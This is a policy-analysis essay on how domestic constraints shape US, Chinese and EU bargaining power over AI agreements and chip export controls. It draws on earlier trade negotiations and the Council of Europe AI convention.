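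Most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after enactment, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in the summer of 2028. Until then, an American negotiator could truthfully say that she lacked some of the powers a strict agreement would require. This explains why she can't promise limits yet, but it does little to get her better terms, because China might ask for the agreement to start later.

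### Does an AI agreement need the Senate?

Trump hasn't needed a Senate vote for what he and Xi have announced so far. The White House set out the September agreement in a fact sheet, and Bessent disclosed the military understanding in a television interview. A president can open a communication channel and tell his armed forces to keep humans in charge of major operations. If Trump had claimed that the Senate prevented him from doing either, Xi would have had little reason to believe him.

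The answer is less clear for a stricter agreement. The senators asked for a "formal agreement", which doesn't have to be a treaty, and a president often has some choice about the form. A deal that required private companies to open their data centers or pause a training run would probably involve Congress, because the president might need a new law to enforce it. Passing that law would take ordinary majorities in both houses and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto, rather than the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs.

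This matters for leverage because Congress would then have to approve a statute rather than the agreement itself. Trump could sign the agreement first and ask for the law later. If China believes he would do this, it will not concede much in advance to satisfy senators.

He may also have more power over the companies than he would need to admit. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalizes how the administration already approves models before release. The White House's SI Force has also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. If the administration can do these things, it will have trouble arguing that it can't promise any testing.

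Trump could create a real constraint by announcing that he would submit any agreement on AI limits to the Senate as a treaty. Thirty-four senators could then block it, and China would have to consider what those senators wanted. He was willing to send Congress his memorandum with Iran in June, but the law on congressional review covers only Iran. Congress would have to pass a similar law for AI, or Trump would have to submit the agreement voluntarily, and presidents have usually preferred to keep their discretion.

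If a president did choose to submit an AI treaty to the Senate, he might face opposition from two sides. Some senators would want stronger verification, and others would object to any limits. The Versailles Treaty also had opponents who disliked it for opposite reasons. China could win over the first group by accepting inspections, but no offer on inspections would satisfy the second.

### Chip exports

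The constraint is much more convincing on chip exports. Xi wants looser controls on advanced chips, and Roytburg described this as one of Xi's top requests for the September summit. Members of both American parties have since become angrier about the chips China already gets.

Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, the leading American maker of AI chips, on November 12. He had acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center business, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). Lawmakers want to know whether the executive was working for China and whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's chips there. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not known of either possibility, but his statement did little to calm members of either party. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate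 Banking Committee on December 17, around the time of the Miami summit.

If Trump told Xi in Miami that Congress would not accept sales of better chips to China, Xi could confirm much of this by watching the hearings. Both parties are angry, and neither is obviously feigning it to influence China. Democrats in particular have no interest in helping Trump bargain. Judged by how easily China can check it and how sincere it appears, congressional opposition is the most believable domestic constraint that an American negotiator could cite on AI.

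#### What the president can undo

The legal constraint is much weaker than the political one. The November 16 rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centers in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licenses for sales to five more countries (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). It is meant to stop Chinese companies from going abroad to rent computing power they can't buy. But the Commerce Department made the rule, and the president can tell the department to change it.

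US negotiators can't easily cite another agency as a constraint if Trump can dismiss its head. Bessent had earlier spoken of differences between the Treasury and Lutnick's Commerce Department over chip restrictions, but after Shenzhen he played them down, saying that Trump's officials were "all committed to following President Trump's instructions". If he later told He Lifeng that the Commerce Department would not allow some concession, He Lifeng could quote that statement back to him.

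It is also an interim final rule, meaning the department issued it without the usual public comment period first and can still revise it. Reports differ on when it takes effect. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives November 19, while Inquisitr reported a 90-day delay, which would mean mid-February. If the later date is right, Trump could offer in Miami to soften the rule before it has stopped any shipments.

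China has to judge how much anger in Congress would hurt the president if he relaxed the chip limits. He would face more hearings, bad press and perhaps a law that took the decision away from him. He can choose to accept those consequences, but he cannot ratify a treaty if thirty-four senators vote against it. Congress could make the constraint much firmer by writing the chip limits into law.

The administration tightened the rule three days before the summit, perhaps simply because it had to respond to a scandal that was four days old. The timing also fits an attempt to tie its own hands, but that would have been an odd purpose for a rule that Trump could reverse on his own.

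China came out of the Shenzhen talks without better chips, and Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip it could buy with a license. This outcome is consistent with Congress having stopped Trump from conceding, but also with his never having meant to concede. His administration had already kept chips off the agenda in September, before the scandal.

#### What a refusal costs

The ability to refuse is useful if the United States only wants to keep its chips, but less so if American negotiators want something in return for them. Suppose they want inspections of Chinese data centers, which would leave the United States 30 points better off and China 20 points worse off. Looser chip rules would leave the United States 10 points worse off and China 25 points better off. Exchanging the two would give the United States a net gain of 20 points and China a net gain of 5.

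If Congress rules out the chips, this exchange is impossible. China will not give up 20 points for nothing, so the Americans have to find something else to offer. The hawks have saved the United States from losing 10 points but kept it from gaining 30. A member of Congress who thinks the chips are worth more than that to American security will still welcome the result, so the example shows only that a credible refusal isn't always a bargaining gain.

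Refusing to relax the controls will also win fewer concessions if China can manage without the chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips. He thought they were probably many years behind, which would make access to better American chips valuable. But the more progress they make, the less China will give up on other issues to get the controls relaxed.

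### What the companies want

American negotiators might say that their AI companies, which lead the world and spend heavily on politics, will not accept limits. That claim became difficult to make on September 23, when the heads of two of the most important companies, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council that AI had become a threat to global security and asked governments to write shared rules.

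Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments. Altman called for fast, shared reporting of incidents and said OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. If Bessent told the Chinese that American industry could never tolerate a slowdown, they could cite Altman's statement to rebut him.

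But a company that asks for rules in New York may resist particular rules in Washington. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim is a critic, and the company might describe its aims differently. Still, a government trying to learn what American companies would accept should look at the bills they support as well as their speeches.

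Other companies disagree with Amodei and Altman more openly, and Roytburg cites Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as an example. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that he worried most about a few companies and countries controlling AI, and defended open models, which anyone can download and run. Anthropic and OpenAI sell closed models and could afford extensive testing more easily than most competitors, so a strict testing regime might suit them better than it would suit smaller companies or those that give their models away.

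This split weakens any general claim that "industry" would oppose an agreement, but a more specific claim could still work. A negotiator could plausibly say that restrictions on open models would set a large part of the American technology sector against her. She could not say that about incident reports, because Altman and Amodei both requested them. China could also design a proposal that the largest developers liked and disregard the other companies' objections, since companies have no vote on an agreement and Trump doesn't need support from all of them.

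Nvidia makes money by selling chips, so a negotiator who wants to refuse Chinese requests for them can hardly cite objections from the industry that matters most. The scandal has probably strengthened the negotiator's position by making it harder for Nvidia to argue for more sales.

### Would China believe an American promise?

Open disagreement in Washington might make any American promise look temporary. The fate of the 2015 Iran agreement gives some support to this worry.

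On AI limits, however, the opposition is asking for more than Trump has offered. The seventeen senators who wrote to him wanted a stronger agreement with China, and the most ambitious bills in Congress come mainly from Democrats. If Trump agreed to limits and a Democrat succeeded him in 2029, the new president would have less reason to abandon them than Trump had to abandon Barack Obama's agreement with Iran. Divided opinion could also make a promise to limit AI more reliable, because some of the president's opponents would protest if he broke it.

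China might worry more about Trump himself. He has rejected global AI rules and supported minimum guardrails on the same day, and his Treasury secretary proposed a formal channel with China in the same week that Trump told the UN he rejected international control. China may wonder which position his officials would follow if an agreement became inconvenient. Ng reported that Trump also told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge. The remark was friendly, but it suggests a promise that lasts only while both men are in power, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

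Wang Zichen, of a think tank in Beijing, saw the September agreements on working-level and military contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. Officials who meet regularly can keep a channel open when their presidents quarrel. They can't force a future president to keep a limit on AI development, so an agreement with such a limit would need a more binding commitment, such as an American law that the president couldn't repeal alone.

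A promise to relax chip controls is harder to believe. Members of both parties oppose relaxing them, Congress could pass a law against it, and the next president could reverse it. In the earlier example, China lost 20 points by accepting inspections and gained 25 from chip access. If China thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that the access will last, the access is worth 15 points, and China will refuse. It would accept only if it thought the chance was above 80 percent.

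The anger in Congress thus makes an American refusal to sell chips more convincing and an American offer to sell them less convincing. Negotiators could partly solve this by exchanging small amounts at a time, with each shipment of chips following a completed inspection. If Congress then stopped the sales, China would have allowed at most one inspection without getting chips in return. But if China later closed its data centers to inspectors, the United States couldn't take back the chips it had already shipped.

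## China: can a one-party state cite constraints at home?

Chinese negotiators have no equivalent of the US Senate to cite as a constraint. The National People's Congress, China's legislature, has the formal power to ratify treaties, but it has not been an independent obstacle to one that the Communist Party leadership wanted. If Chinese diplomats said the legislature would never accept an agreement on AI limits, the Americans would probably suspect that the leadership had told it to refuse. Putnam argued that diplomats from a secure dictatorship are less able than those from a democracy to claim credibly that domestic pressure rules out a bad deal.

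But his broad sense of ratification leaves room for other ratifiers. In China they could include the Politburo Standing Committee (the handful of leaders at the top of the party), the armed forces, the ministries and the big state-owned companies. Ordinary people have no vote on a treaty, but they can make trouble for leaders who sign an unpopular one. These constraints may be real, but foreign governments can't see most of them at work.

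### Protest as a signal

Street protest is the most visible domestic constraint a one-party state can cite. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argued that an authoritarian government can use anti-foreign protests to show other countries that it will not back down. Such protests are risky because they can threaten the government's stability and are damaging to repress. A government that planned to settle would rather avoid that risk, so allowing protests suggests to foreigners that it intends to stand firm. Protests also make conceding more dangerous, which gives the other side a reason to offer more before the unrest grows. By the same logic, a government that prevents protests shows that it wants room to settle.

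Weiss's evidence comes from two crises. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. China allowed large demonstrations, and protesters stoned the American embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan island, and the Chinese pilot died. This time the Chinese authorities prevented street protests, and they released the American crew after eleven days. Weiss found that China's handling of protest affected how resolved the Americans thought China was.

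Weiss argues that ending a protest also does a government political harm. This is her answer to the objection that a state that permits a protest can also end it, so a crowd that the police could clear in an afternoon proves very little. Her book *Powerful Patriots*, the subject of The Diplomat's *Jessica Chen Weiss* (2014), challenges the common belief that the party can start and stop nationalism whenever it likes.

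Events inside the leadership in 1999 give her some support. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith 1999) reports that the top leaders seem to have believed that the bombing was an accident, or at least not Clinton's policy. They told the public otherwise, partly because they feared that the anger would turn on them. Only weeks before, more than 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong movement had staged a silent protest outside the leadership compound. In June, Beijing rejected an American envoy's explanation of the bombing. Fewsmith thinks one reason was that the government couldn't reverse course so soon after fanning public anger for a month. So even a constraint that leaders helped to create can limit them for a while.

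It didn't limit them for long. By September the two presidents had agreed to resume trade talks, so the Americans could just wait. Weiss's evidence is also more about what the Americans believed than about whether China got better terms.

Protest is unlikely to give Beijing much leverage in talks on AI limits. People take to the streets over a bombed embassy, but they almost certainly won't over a clause on testing AI models. Tighter chip controls might provoke protests, but by allowing them the government would risk its own stability for modestly better terms.

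### Joining the World Trade Organization

China had been trying to join the world trade system since 1986. Fewsmith believes that a large Politburo meeting in February 1999 approved major concessions, which Premier Zhu Rongji took to Washington in April. President Clinton turned the offer down after his domestic advisers warned that Congress would block a deal without more protection for American unions and industries. American trade officials then published a 17-page list of what China had offered.

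The list caused an uproar in Beijing, where critics called Zhu a traitor. *Behind China's World Trade Organization agreement with the USA* (Lai 2001) reports that six ministries and a state bureau asked why nobody had consulted them. Even the party group in the legislature, led by Zhu's rival Li Peng, questioned the concessions.

Chinese officials pointed the Americans to this opposition, at least in public. Wu Yi, who had helped negotiate the offer, told reporters that the government would consult big companies such as China Telecom and could drop the idea if people thought the United States was asking too much.

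The Americans probably believed that the opposition was real. Even before Zhu's trip, Dumbaugh (1999) had told Congress in *China-U.S. Summitry* that domestic factors hamstrung officials on both sides. After the two governments reached a deal in November, an American official told *Time* that the United States had been able to respond to the "genuine political concerns" of Zhu and President Jiang Zemin.

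Whether the terms moved is harder to say. By Lai's account, the last disputes ended like this:

| Issue | What the Americans wanted | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| China's status | Middle-level developed country | Developing country |
| Telecommunications | Foreign control of companies | A foreign share of 49–50 percent |
| Fertilizer | An end to the state's monopoly on sales | The monopoly stayed |
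| Textile quotas | Quotas until 2010 | Quotas until 2005, then safeguards against import surges |

China gained little compared with April's offer. The results in the table look like Chinese successes because the table compares them with American demands, and China had already rejected the textile demand in April. Fewsmith judged the two deals roughly equal in strength. On telecommunications, the published American list showed China accepting 51 percent foreign ownership, but the Chinese said they had offered only 49 percent.

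A remark that Lai attributes to Jiang may explain why so little changed. Defending Zhu before the Politburo, Jiang reportedly said that there had been high, middle and low bottom lines, and that Zhu had gone to the lowest without crossing it. If so, China had already reached its lowest bottom line in April. That limit may have stopped the Americans from getting more, but the uproar at home doesn't seem to have raised it much.

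Clinton also had reasons to return to the talks. American companies protested at once when he refused the offer, and within a week he had promised Zhu a deal by the end of the year.

The Chinese leaders were trying to overcome domestic opposition, not to tie their own hands with it. Zhu wanted foreign competition to force state-owned companies to reform, so he was using an international agreement against his opponents at home. *Domestic politics and the US-China WTO agreement* likewise describes reformist leaders using their authority to get around opposition, by telling the press to avoid sensational coverage and by having Jiang take charge of the talks himself. Lai concludes that the opposition delayed the agreement but couldn't prevent it. A foreign government that remembers this will be slower to believe that Chinese ministries can block a deal.

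### The trade draft of 2019

Twenty years later, Chinese leaders did reject a draft. By the spring of 2019, Vice Premier Liu He and his American counterparts had a text of nearly 150 pages to end the trade war that Trump had begun. In early May, Beijing sent it back with heavy cuts. China had deleted its commitments to change its laws from all seven chapters, according to *China backtracked on US terms for deal*, a Reuters report in the Deccan Chronicle. Two days after Beijing returned the draft, Trump announced that he would raise tariffs on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10 to 25 percent.

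In private, Chinese negotiators said they "couldn't touch the laws", according to an American official. A Chinese official explained that changing a law required special procedures that took time. Liu offered to make the same changes by decree of the State Council, China's cabinet, but Robert Lighthizer, the American trade representative, refused (Lawder 2019, *U.S.-China trade talks stall over draft deal revisions*).

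The Americans had good reason to doubt the legal explanation, because the party could get a law passed quickly when it wanted one. Brookings' *A primer on how Chinese law might enforce a US-China trade deal* reports that the legislature had just rushed through a law on foreign investment, apparently because of these same talks. The legislature held an extra session in January, changed the text days before the final vote and passed the law in March, three months after the first reading.

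The real obstacle seems to have been the Politburo Standing Committee. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Bob Davis and Lingling Wei* (2020), Wei, a journalist who covered the talks, says that Xi put the draft to the committee's other six members in April. Three of them, all his allies, rejected it, mainly because it favored the United States. They objected in particular to a requirement that China change specific laws by certain dates or face tariffs. According to Wei, Xi needed the committee's consensus despite his power, and signing would have given his enemies something to use against him.

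But Wei also says that Xi had cold feet because the Chinese economy was recovering and he thought time was on his side. If so, part of the explanation is that no deal had become a better outcome for him. Dotson (2019), in *What Derailed the U.S.-China Trade Talks?*, thinks Xi was almost certainly among those who demanded the cuts, and lists other possible causes, including pressure from state-owned companies that stood to lose subsidies. Zhou and Wu, in *Was this the moment US-China trade talks fell apart?*, report a Chinese version in which the Americans had kept adding demands.

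Lighthizer thought China was going back on its word and did not treat the constraint as a reason to offer more. This is a disadvantage of having a ratifier that meets behind closed doors. Foreign governments can count the votes when the US Senate rejects a treaty, but in 2019 the Americans saw deleted paragraphs, which looked the same whether Liu's superiors had overruled him or he had never meant to keep his promises.

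The terms had changed by the "Phase One" deal of December 2019, which did not commit China to change specific intellectual property laws and regulations or to end subsidies. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire's *China's Hard-Liners Win a Round in Trump's Trade Deal* (2019), wrote that Xi and his hard-line supporters might see this as vindication. But China had faced months of higher tariffs before getting these terms, and the two sides had settled for a smaller deal that left out the hardest questions, much as the test ban treaty did in 1963.

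China's public commitments held up less well. After the talks collapsed, China announced three "red lines", one of which was that American tariffs must not remain after a deal. Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, wrote in *Trump Hands China an Easy Win in the Trade War* that Chinese leaders could not possibly yield on the red lines now that they were public. Yet Phase One kept the 25 percent tariffs on $250 billion of goods, according to SinoInsider's *Geopolitics Watch* (2019). Another red line concerned American expectations of how much China would buy, and China promised purchases that Davis, Wei's co-author, considered unrealistic even before the pandemic.

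The episode may still help China in later talks. In the earlier bluffing example, the other side makes a low offer if it thinks the chance that the constraint is real is below one in three. Suppose American officials once put the chance that the Standing Committee would reject a poor deal at 25 percent, but raised it to 40 after 2019. They would now do better to make the higher offer. But they might also insist that the committee approve a text before they concede anything for it.

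### What China wants on AI

China had four main aims in 2025 and 2026. It wanted AI to stay under human control. Xi urged this at the White House in September, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). China also wanted the United States to loosen its chip controls. It promoted open models, though Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were also discussing limits on foreign access to the most capable ones. Finally, it wanted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025.

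A domestic constraint helps a government refuse demands, so it is little help in getting most of what China wants. China is asking for cooperation on safety, and hardliners in Beijing cannot make the United States sell chips. A constraint would be useful if the United States asked for inspections of Chinese data centers or strict limits on Chinese developers, and China wanted concessions in return.

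The Foreign Ministry's public statements rely on other arguments. After Washington tightened its chip rules in November, a spokesman called them economic coercion and said they violated understandings between the two governments and the legitimate rights of Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). A few days earlier, a colleague had called China's position on chips "consistent" and accused the Americans of overstretching the idea of national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Neither mentioned a law, an agency or an industry that would stop Beijing from making a deal. The ministry presents the companies as victims the government is defending and doesn't suggest that the government needs their consent. Officials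 may speak differently in private.

Chinese specialists tend to attribute the limits of cooperation to US-China rivalry. A scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety evaluation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, also wants practical cooperation alongside competition.

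#### Laws and agencies it could cite

China may soon have a relevant law that its negotiators can cite. On October 16, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of technologies banned or restricted from export. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), companies could not export 14 of the 40 at all and would need licenses for the other 26. If the Americans asked to examine a Chinese model closely, a negotiator could reply that the list forbids it, and the Americans could check the list themselves.

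They could also see that the list is only a draft, written by people who answer to the same leadership as the negotiator. The American chip rule has the same weakness. China would probably gain more by offering to relax the list in exchange for chips than by claiming it can't relax it.

An objection from a Chinese security agency would be harder to dismiss, because these agencies would have obvious reasons to keep American inspectors out of data centers. But Lai reports that after the 1999 bombing the State Security Ministry urged Jiang to recall China's ambassador from Washington, and Jiang refused. American officials who know this will assume that Xi can overrule his security agencies too.

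### Principle in place of a legislature

Chinese negotiators often say that they cannot compromise on a matter of principle. In May 2019 the party's main newspaper promised that China would never make concessions on "major issues of principle". Schelling argued that a principle can commit a negotiator because it gives her a natural place to stop, and she loses credibility if she abandons it. He thought she would find it harder to look immovable about a particular number, since the next one would do almost as well.

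Senators can reject a treaty whatever the president thinks, but a government that declares a principle also decides what it means. In 2019 China would not promise to change its laws, but it offered to make the same changes by decree. The principle seems to have been that a foreign country must not dictate Chinese legislation, which left China plenty of room to compromise on the substance.

Sovereignty may therefore affect the form of an AI agreement more than the division of the gains. China might refuse an American text prescribing how it regulates its developers, but accept nearly identical limits if each country adopts its own. The presidents' statements in September took roughly this form. The Americans would lose little by agreeing to it, unless they thought a Chinese promise was worth less when China had written the rules itself.

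Citing a principle also gives the other side less information than citing a ratifier. If thirty-four senators oppose a treaty, the other side can ask what would change their minds. But if China says that inspections violate its sovereignty, the Americans don't know whether replacing inspectors with sensors would solve the problem or whether nothing would. They may conclude that no offer is worth making, so citing a principle can work as a flat refusal but is less effective at drawing out a better offer.

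### Does concentrated power help?

One view, which follows Putnam's reasoning, is that concentrated power weakens China's bargaining position because the more completely Xi controls the party, the less anyone believes that it prevents him from signing. He also negotiates with Trump in person, so he can't say that he must consult his superiors, as Liu He could. The best evidence against this view is the events of 2019, which suggest that even Xi needed his colleagues' agreement. But the three who objected were his allies, and American negotiators might reasonably suspect that they did so because he wanted them to.

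The opposite view is that China makes up for its weaker bargaining leverage by being better able to carry out an agreement. A Chinese leader who agrees to AI limits does not need a two-thirds legislative vote and can order companies and ministries to comply. He also faces no election that might bring to power a successor hostile to the agreement. The other side should therefore be willing to concede more for a promise that China is likely to keep.

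This second argument is sound about signing an agreement but weaker about keeping it. A leader who can limit his own authority can remove those limits by the same means, and the earlier models suggested that a promise is more credible when several people must consent before a government can break it. Brookings notes that the party can overturn or ignore Chinese laws when politically expedient. So even the legal changes Lighthizer demanded might have bound China less than he hoped.

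Chinese leaders also depend on ministries to carry out their promises. The ministries that Zhu and Jiang bypassed in 1999 still had to apply the new trade rules, and Lai expected their cooperation to be difficult to win. A ministry that has no say over an agreement can still undermine it by doing little to implement it. On AI, the leadership would be relying on officials whose job is to help Chinese companies catch up with American ones.

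Outsiders would also have trouble detecting a violation in China, which has no opposition party or free press to expose one. If an American company broke an agreed limit, an employee might tell a newspaper, or senators might hold hearings. American negotiators thus have more reason to insist on inspection, which China is likely to object to most. An incident channel avoids most of this problem, because each side can see whether the other answers.

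## The European Union: adopted law and parliamentary consent as constraints

European negotiators resemble the agent in Schelling's house example, whose board has set a maximum price and may not meet again for months. They work under instructions from 27 governments, and many of their agreements need the consent of a parliament they don't control. In trade disputes with the United States, these constraints have helped the EU resist demands to change its own policies. The constraints have done little to make other countries adopt European policies, and the evidence so far suggests the same is true of AI.

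### How the EU negotiates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, negotiates for the member states in most talks on trade and market rules. It first needs authorization from their ministers in the Council of the European Union, who usually attach a mandate setting out what it should seek. The ministers also decide whether to sign the resulting agreement and whether to conclude it (the EU's term for ratifying). On most subjects this takes a qualified majority of at least 15 governments representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, but a few require unanimity.

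The European Parliament must also consent if the agreement covers a field in which Parliament shares the power to make law, such as trade or AI regulation. It can approve or reject the text but can't amend it, so it fits Putnam's idea of a ratifier better than the US Senate did in the Panama case.

Laws that the EU has already adopted also constrain it. The Commission has to propose any change, and the Parliament and the Council both have to pass it, which often takes a year or more. The president of the Commission therefore cannot rewrite the AI Act alone, whereas President Trump can tell the Commerce Department to rewrite a chip rule. Foreign governments can confirm the constraint by reading the law and the EU's voting rules.

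In February 2010 the Parliament vetoed an agreement with the United States that gave American counterterrorism investigators access to European bank-transfer data. The Americans then accepted new safeguards, including a role for the EU police agency Europol in checking their requests, and the Parliament approved the revised version in July. The first agreement was temporary, so new talks were due anyway, but the Parliament's refusal is the most obvious reason for the new terms.

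The EU's own negotiators have usually seen these rules as a handicap. Hugo Paemen, who led the European side in the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, complained that member states reveal their positions in Council meetings, so the Commission cannot hide its bottom line. He also thought the need for internal agreement left the EU with little to offer and made it slow in the final hours of a negotiation.

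### What the trade disputes show

Meunier argued in *What Single Voice?* (2000) that Paemen's handicap can be an advantage, depending on which side wants to change existing policy. Suppose the United States wants the EU to cut its farm subsidies in half. One member state would accept a cut of at most 10 percent, and a qualified majority would accept 30 percent. Under majority voting, the Americans get 30 percent. If every member has a veto, the EU can offer only 10 percent, and in Meunier's model the Americans accept because it is better than no cut.

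Now suppose the EU wants the United States to cut its subsidies, and the United States is willing to cut them by 5 percent. The EU's members would all prefer a larger cut, but the result is 5 percent under either voting rule, because the United States can keep its existing policy. A European veto only makes the EU less likely to ask for a cut.

Mandates have a similar effect. When the EU is defending its own policy, a negotiator who must clear every move with the member states can convincingly say that her offer is final. When it wants change abroad, the same restrictions give her no leverage and make a deal harder to reach.

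Meunier tested the argument on three disputes with the United States, one of which changed partway through:

| Dispute | Who wanted change | How the EU decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm subsidies, 1992 | United States | Loose mandate, weakened veto | A deal despite French opposition |
| Farm subsidies, 1993 | United States | Veto restored, close supervision | Terms moved back towards France |
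| Government contracts, 1990–94 | EU | Qualified majority | The United States met several EU demands |
| Air travel, from 1992 | United States | No joint mandate at first | The United States signed with members one at a time |

The farm dispute is the most informative because the EU changed its rules during the talks. In November 1992, at Blair House in Washington, the Commission's negotiators agreed to cut the volume of subsidized exports by 21 percent over six years. France said the negotiators had exceeded their mandate. After months of farmers' protests and a change of government in Paris, the member states decided in September 1993 to supervise the Commission constantly and to approve the final result by consensus, which gave France a veto again.

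The Americans had said they would not reopen the deal, but in December they did. The revised terms measured the export cuts from a later starting point, which let the Europeans export eight million more tons of subsidized grain. A "peace clause" protecting European subsidies from legal challenge now ran for nine years instead of six. Clark and colleagues quote a member of the American delegation who wrote that the French had achieved "a significant watering down" of the agreement.

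The Americans faced other pressures besides France's veto. Their fast-track authority expired on December 15, 1993, so they risked losing the whole Uruguay Round if they held out. Germany had also moved towards the French position over the summer. But the deadline put pressure on the Americans only because a European refusal could make them miss it, so the veto probably mattered.

It is less clear whether Europe as a whole gained. Meunier measures the EU's bargaining power from the opponent's point of view, so any concession that Washington fails to get counts as European strength. The Commission and every member state except France and Ireland had at first opposed reopening the deal. As in Panama, the most reluctant ratifiers gained more than the negotiator. The EU also lost credibility in the episode, because trading partners began to ask whether the Commission could deliver what it signed.

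In the dispute over government contracts, the EU wanted access to American public purchasing, and a veto by a member state would have hurt the EU's position. The EU had adopted a law giving European bidders a 3 percent price preference, which it offered to drop in return for that access. The United States tried to divide the Europeans by making a separate telecommunications deal with Germany, which had opposed the preference from the start. Germany could have blocked the law under a unanimity rule, but the EU used majority voting, and the United States accepted several European demands in 1994. The EU had leverage because it could threaten to close part of its market, a possibility that Meunier's simplest model leaves out.

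When the member states negotiated separately over air travel, the United States used deals with smaller countries to put pressure on the larger ones. Britain, France and Germany resisted American demands for open competition on transatlantic routes, but smaller countries wanted it for their airlines. The United States signed its first "open skies" agreement with the Netherlands in 1992. By the time the member states gave the Commission a limited mandate in 1996, the Americans already had much of what they wanted.

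Clark and colleagues looked for a broader pattern in 75 cases under Section 301, the law that lets the United States retaliate against trade practices it considers unfair. American negotiators did less well against the EU than against Japan, Taiwan or South Korea, and less well against governments with more domestic constraints. But the EU was also the only major target about as able as the United States to withstand a trade war. Japan, by comparison, was roughly four times as exposed as the United States after adjusting for the size of the two economies. The EU's success may therefore owe as much to its market as to its voting rules.

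The Kennedy Round of the 1960s is an older case that is harder to explain by Europe's size. Meunier adds it to the disputes she had studied earlier in her 2005 book, which opens with the chapter *A Single European Voice in Trade*. She found that the results clearly favored the Europeans, although their common market had only six members and they depended on American military protection. France had just forced the other members to accept that any of them could veto decisions affecting its vital interests. The case supports her argument, but four hand-picked disputes can't show how often a veto helps.

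### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization with 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international AI treaty. It requires governments to make sure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed seven participants and experts for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks, although the United States had no vote.

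Their biggest dispute was over private companies. The Americans would accept binding rules only on AI used by public authorities or by companies working for them. They wanted each country to choose whether to cover other companies, and argued that Washington could not sign otherwise. Hoxtell traces this position to American politics. Congress had not passed a general AI law, and President Biden's existing powers let him direct federal agencies but gave him much less control over companies.

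The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country opted out. It also had to consider the EU's own AI Act, which was still under negotiation and would place duties on companies as well as governments. Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to companies.

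The Americans got most of what they wanted. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion* (2025) reproduce Article 3, which requires each country to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. Each country must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, but it can do this either by applying the convention's principles or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it will do, a requirement the Commission had pressed for. PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, still called the arrangement "a significant loophole".

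The Americans cited limits at home, the other side seems to have believed they might not sign, and the text moved towards the American position. But the Europeans had other reasons to give way. Hoxtell reports that many EU governments, including France and Germany, cared more about attracting signatories than about an ambitious text. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) noted that European countries wanted the support of the country with the leading AI companies.

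The AI Act also meant that the EU gave up little by making the concession. Companies operating in Europe would have duties under the Act whatever the treaty said, so the Commission was giving up only the chance to extend similar duties elsewhere. The Act protected the EU from having to weaken its own rules, but it gave the EU no way to make the United States adopt them.

#### The exemption for national security

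The positions were reversed on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it, partly so that governments such as China's could not join without accepting limits on how their security services used AI. EU member states insisted that national security was their own responsibility, and the Council gave the Commission no mandate to include it. The Americans eventually accepted that the EU and other states could not change their position, and the treaty exempts activities that protect national security.

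This is stronger evidence for the conjecture. The EU was defending an existing arrangement, its negotiators lacked authority to change it, and the United States conceded. Still, other countries wanted the exemption too, and the United States gave up little by accepting it, since it also exempted American security agencies. The exemption also weakened the treaty, which is a success only for the governments that wanted to keep control.

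The wait for a mandate also delayed the talks. The negotiating committee first met in April 2022, but the Commission did not receive its mandate until November, and serious negotiations began only the following spring. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the process because the EU had not yet settled the AI Act.

#### What the concession bought

The European Parliament consented to the treaty in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Given that majority, Parliament was probably never much of a threat to the treaty. The member governments approved it in April, and the EU ratified it on May 15 (Council of Europe, 2026). In the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU declares that it will apply the convention's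 principles to private companies through the AI Act.

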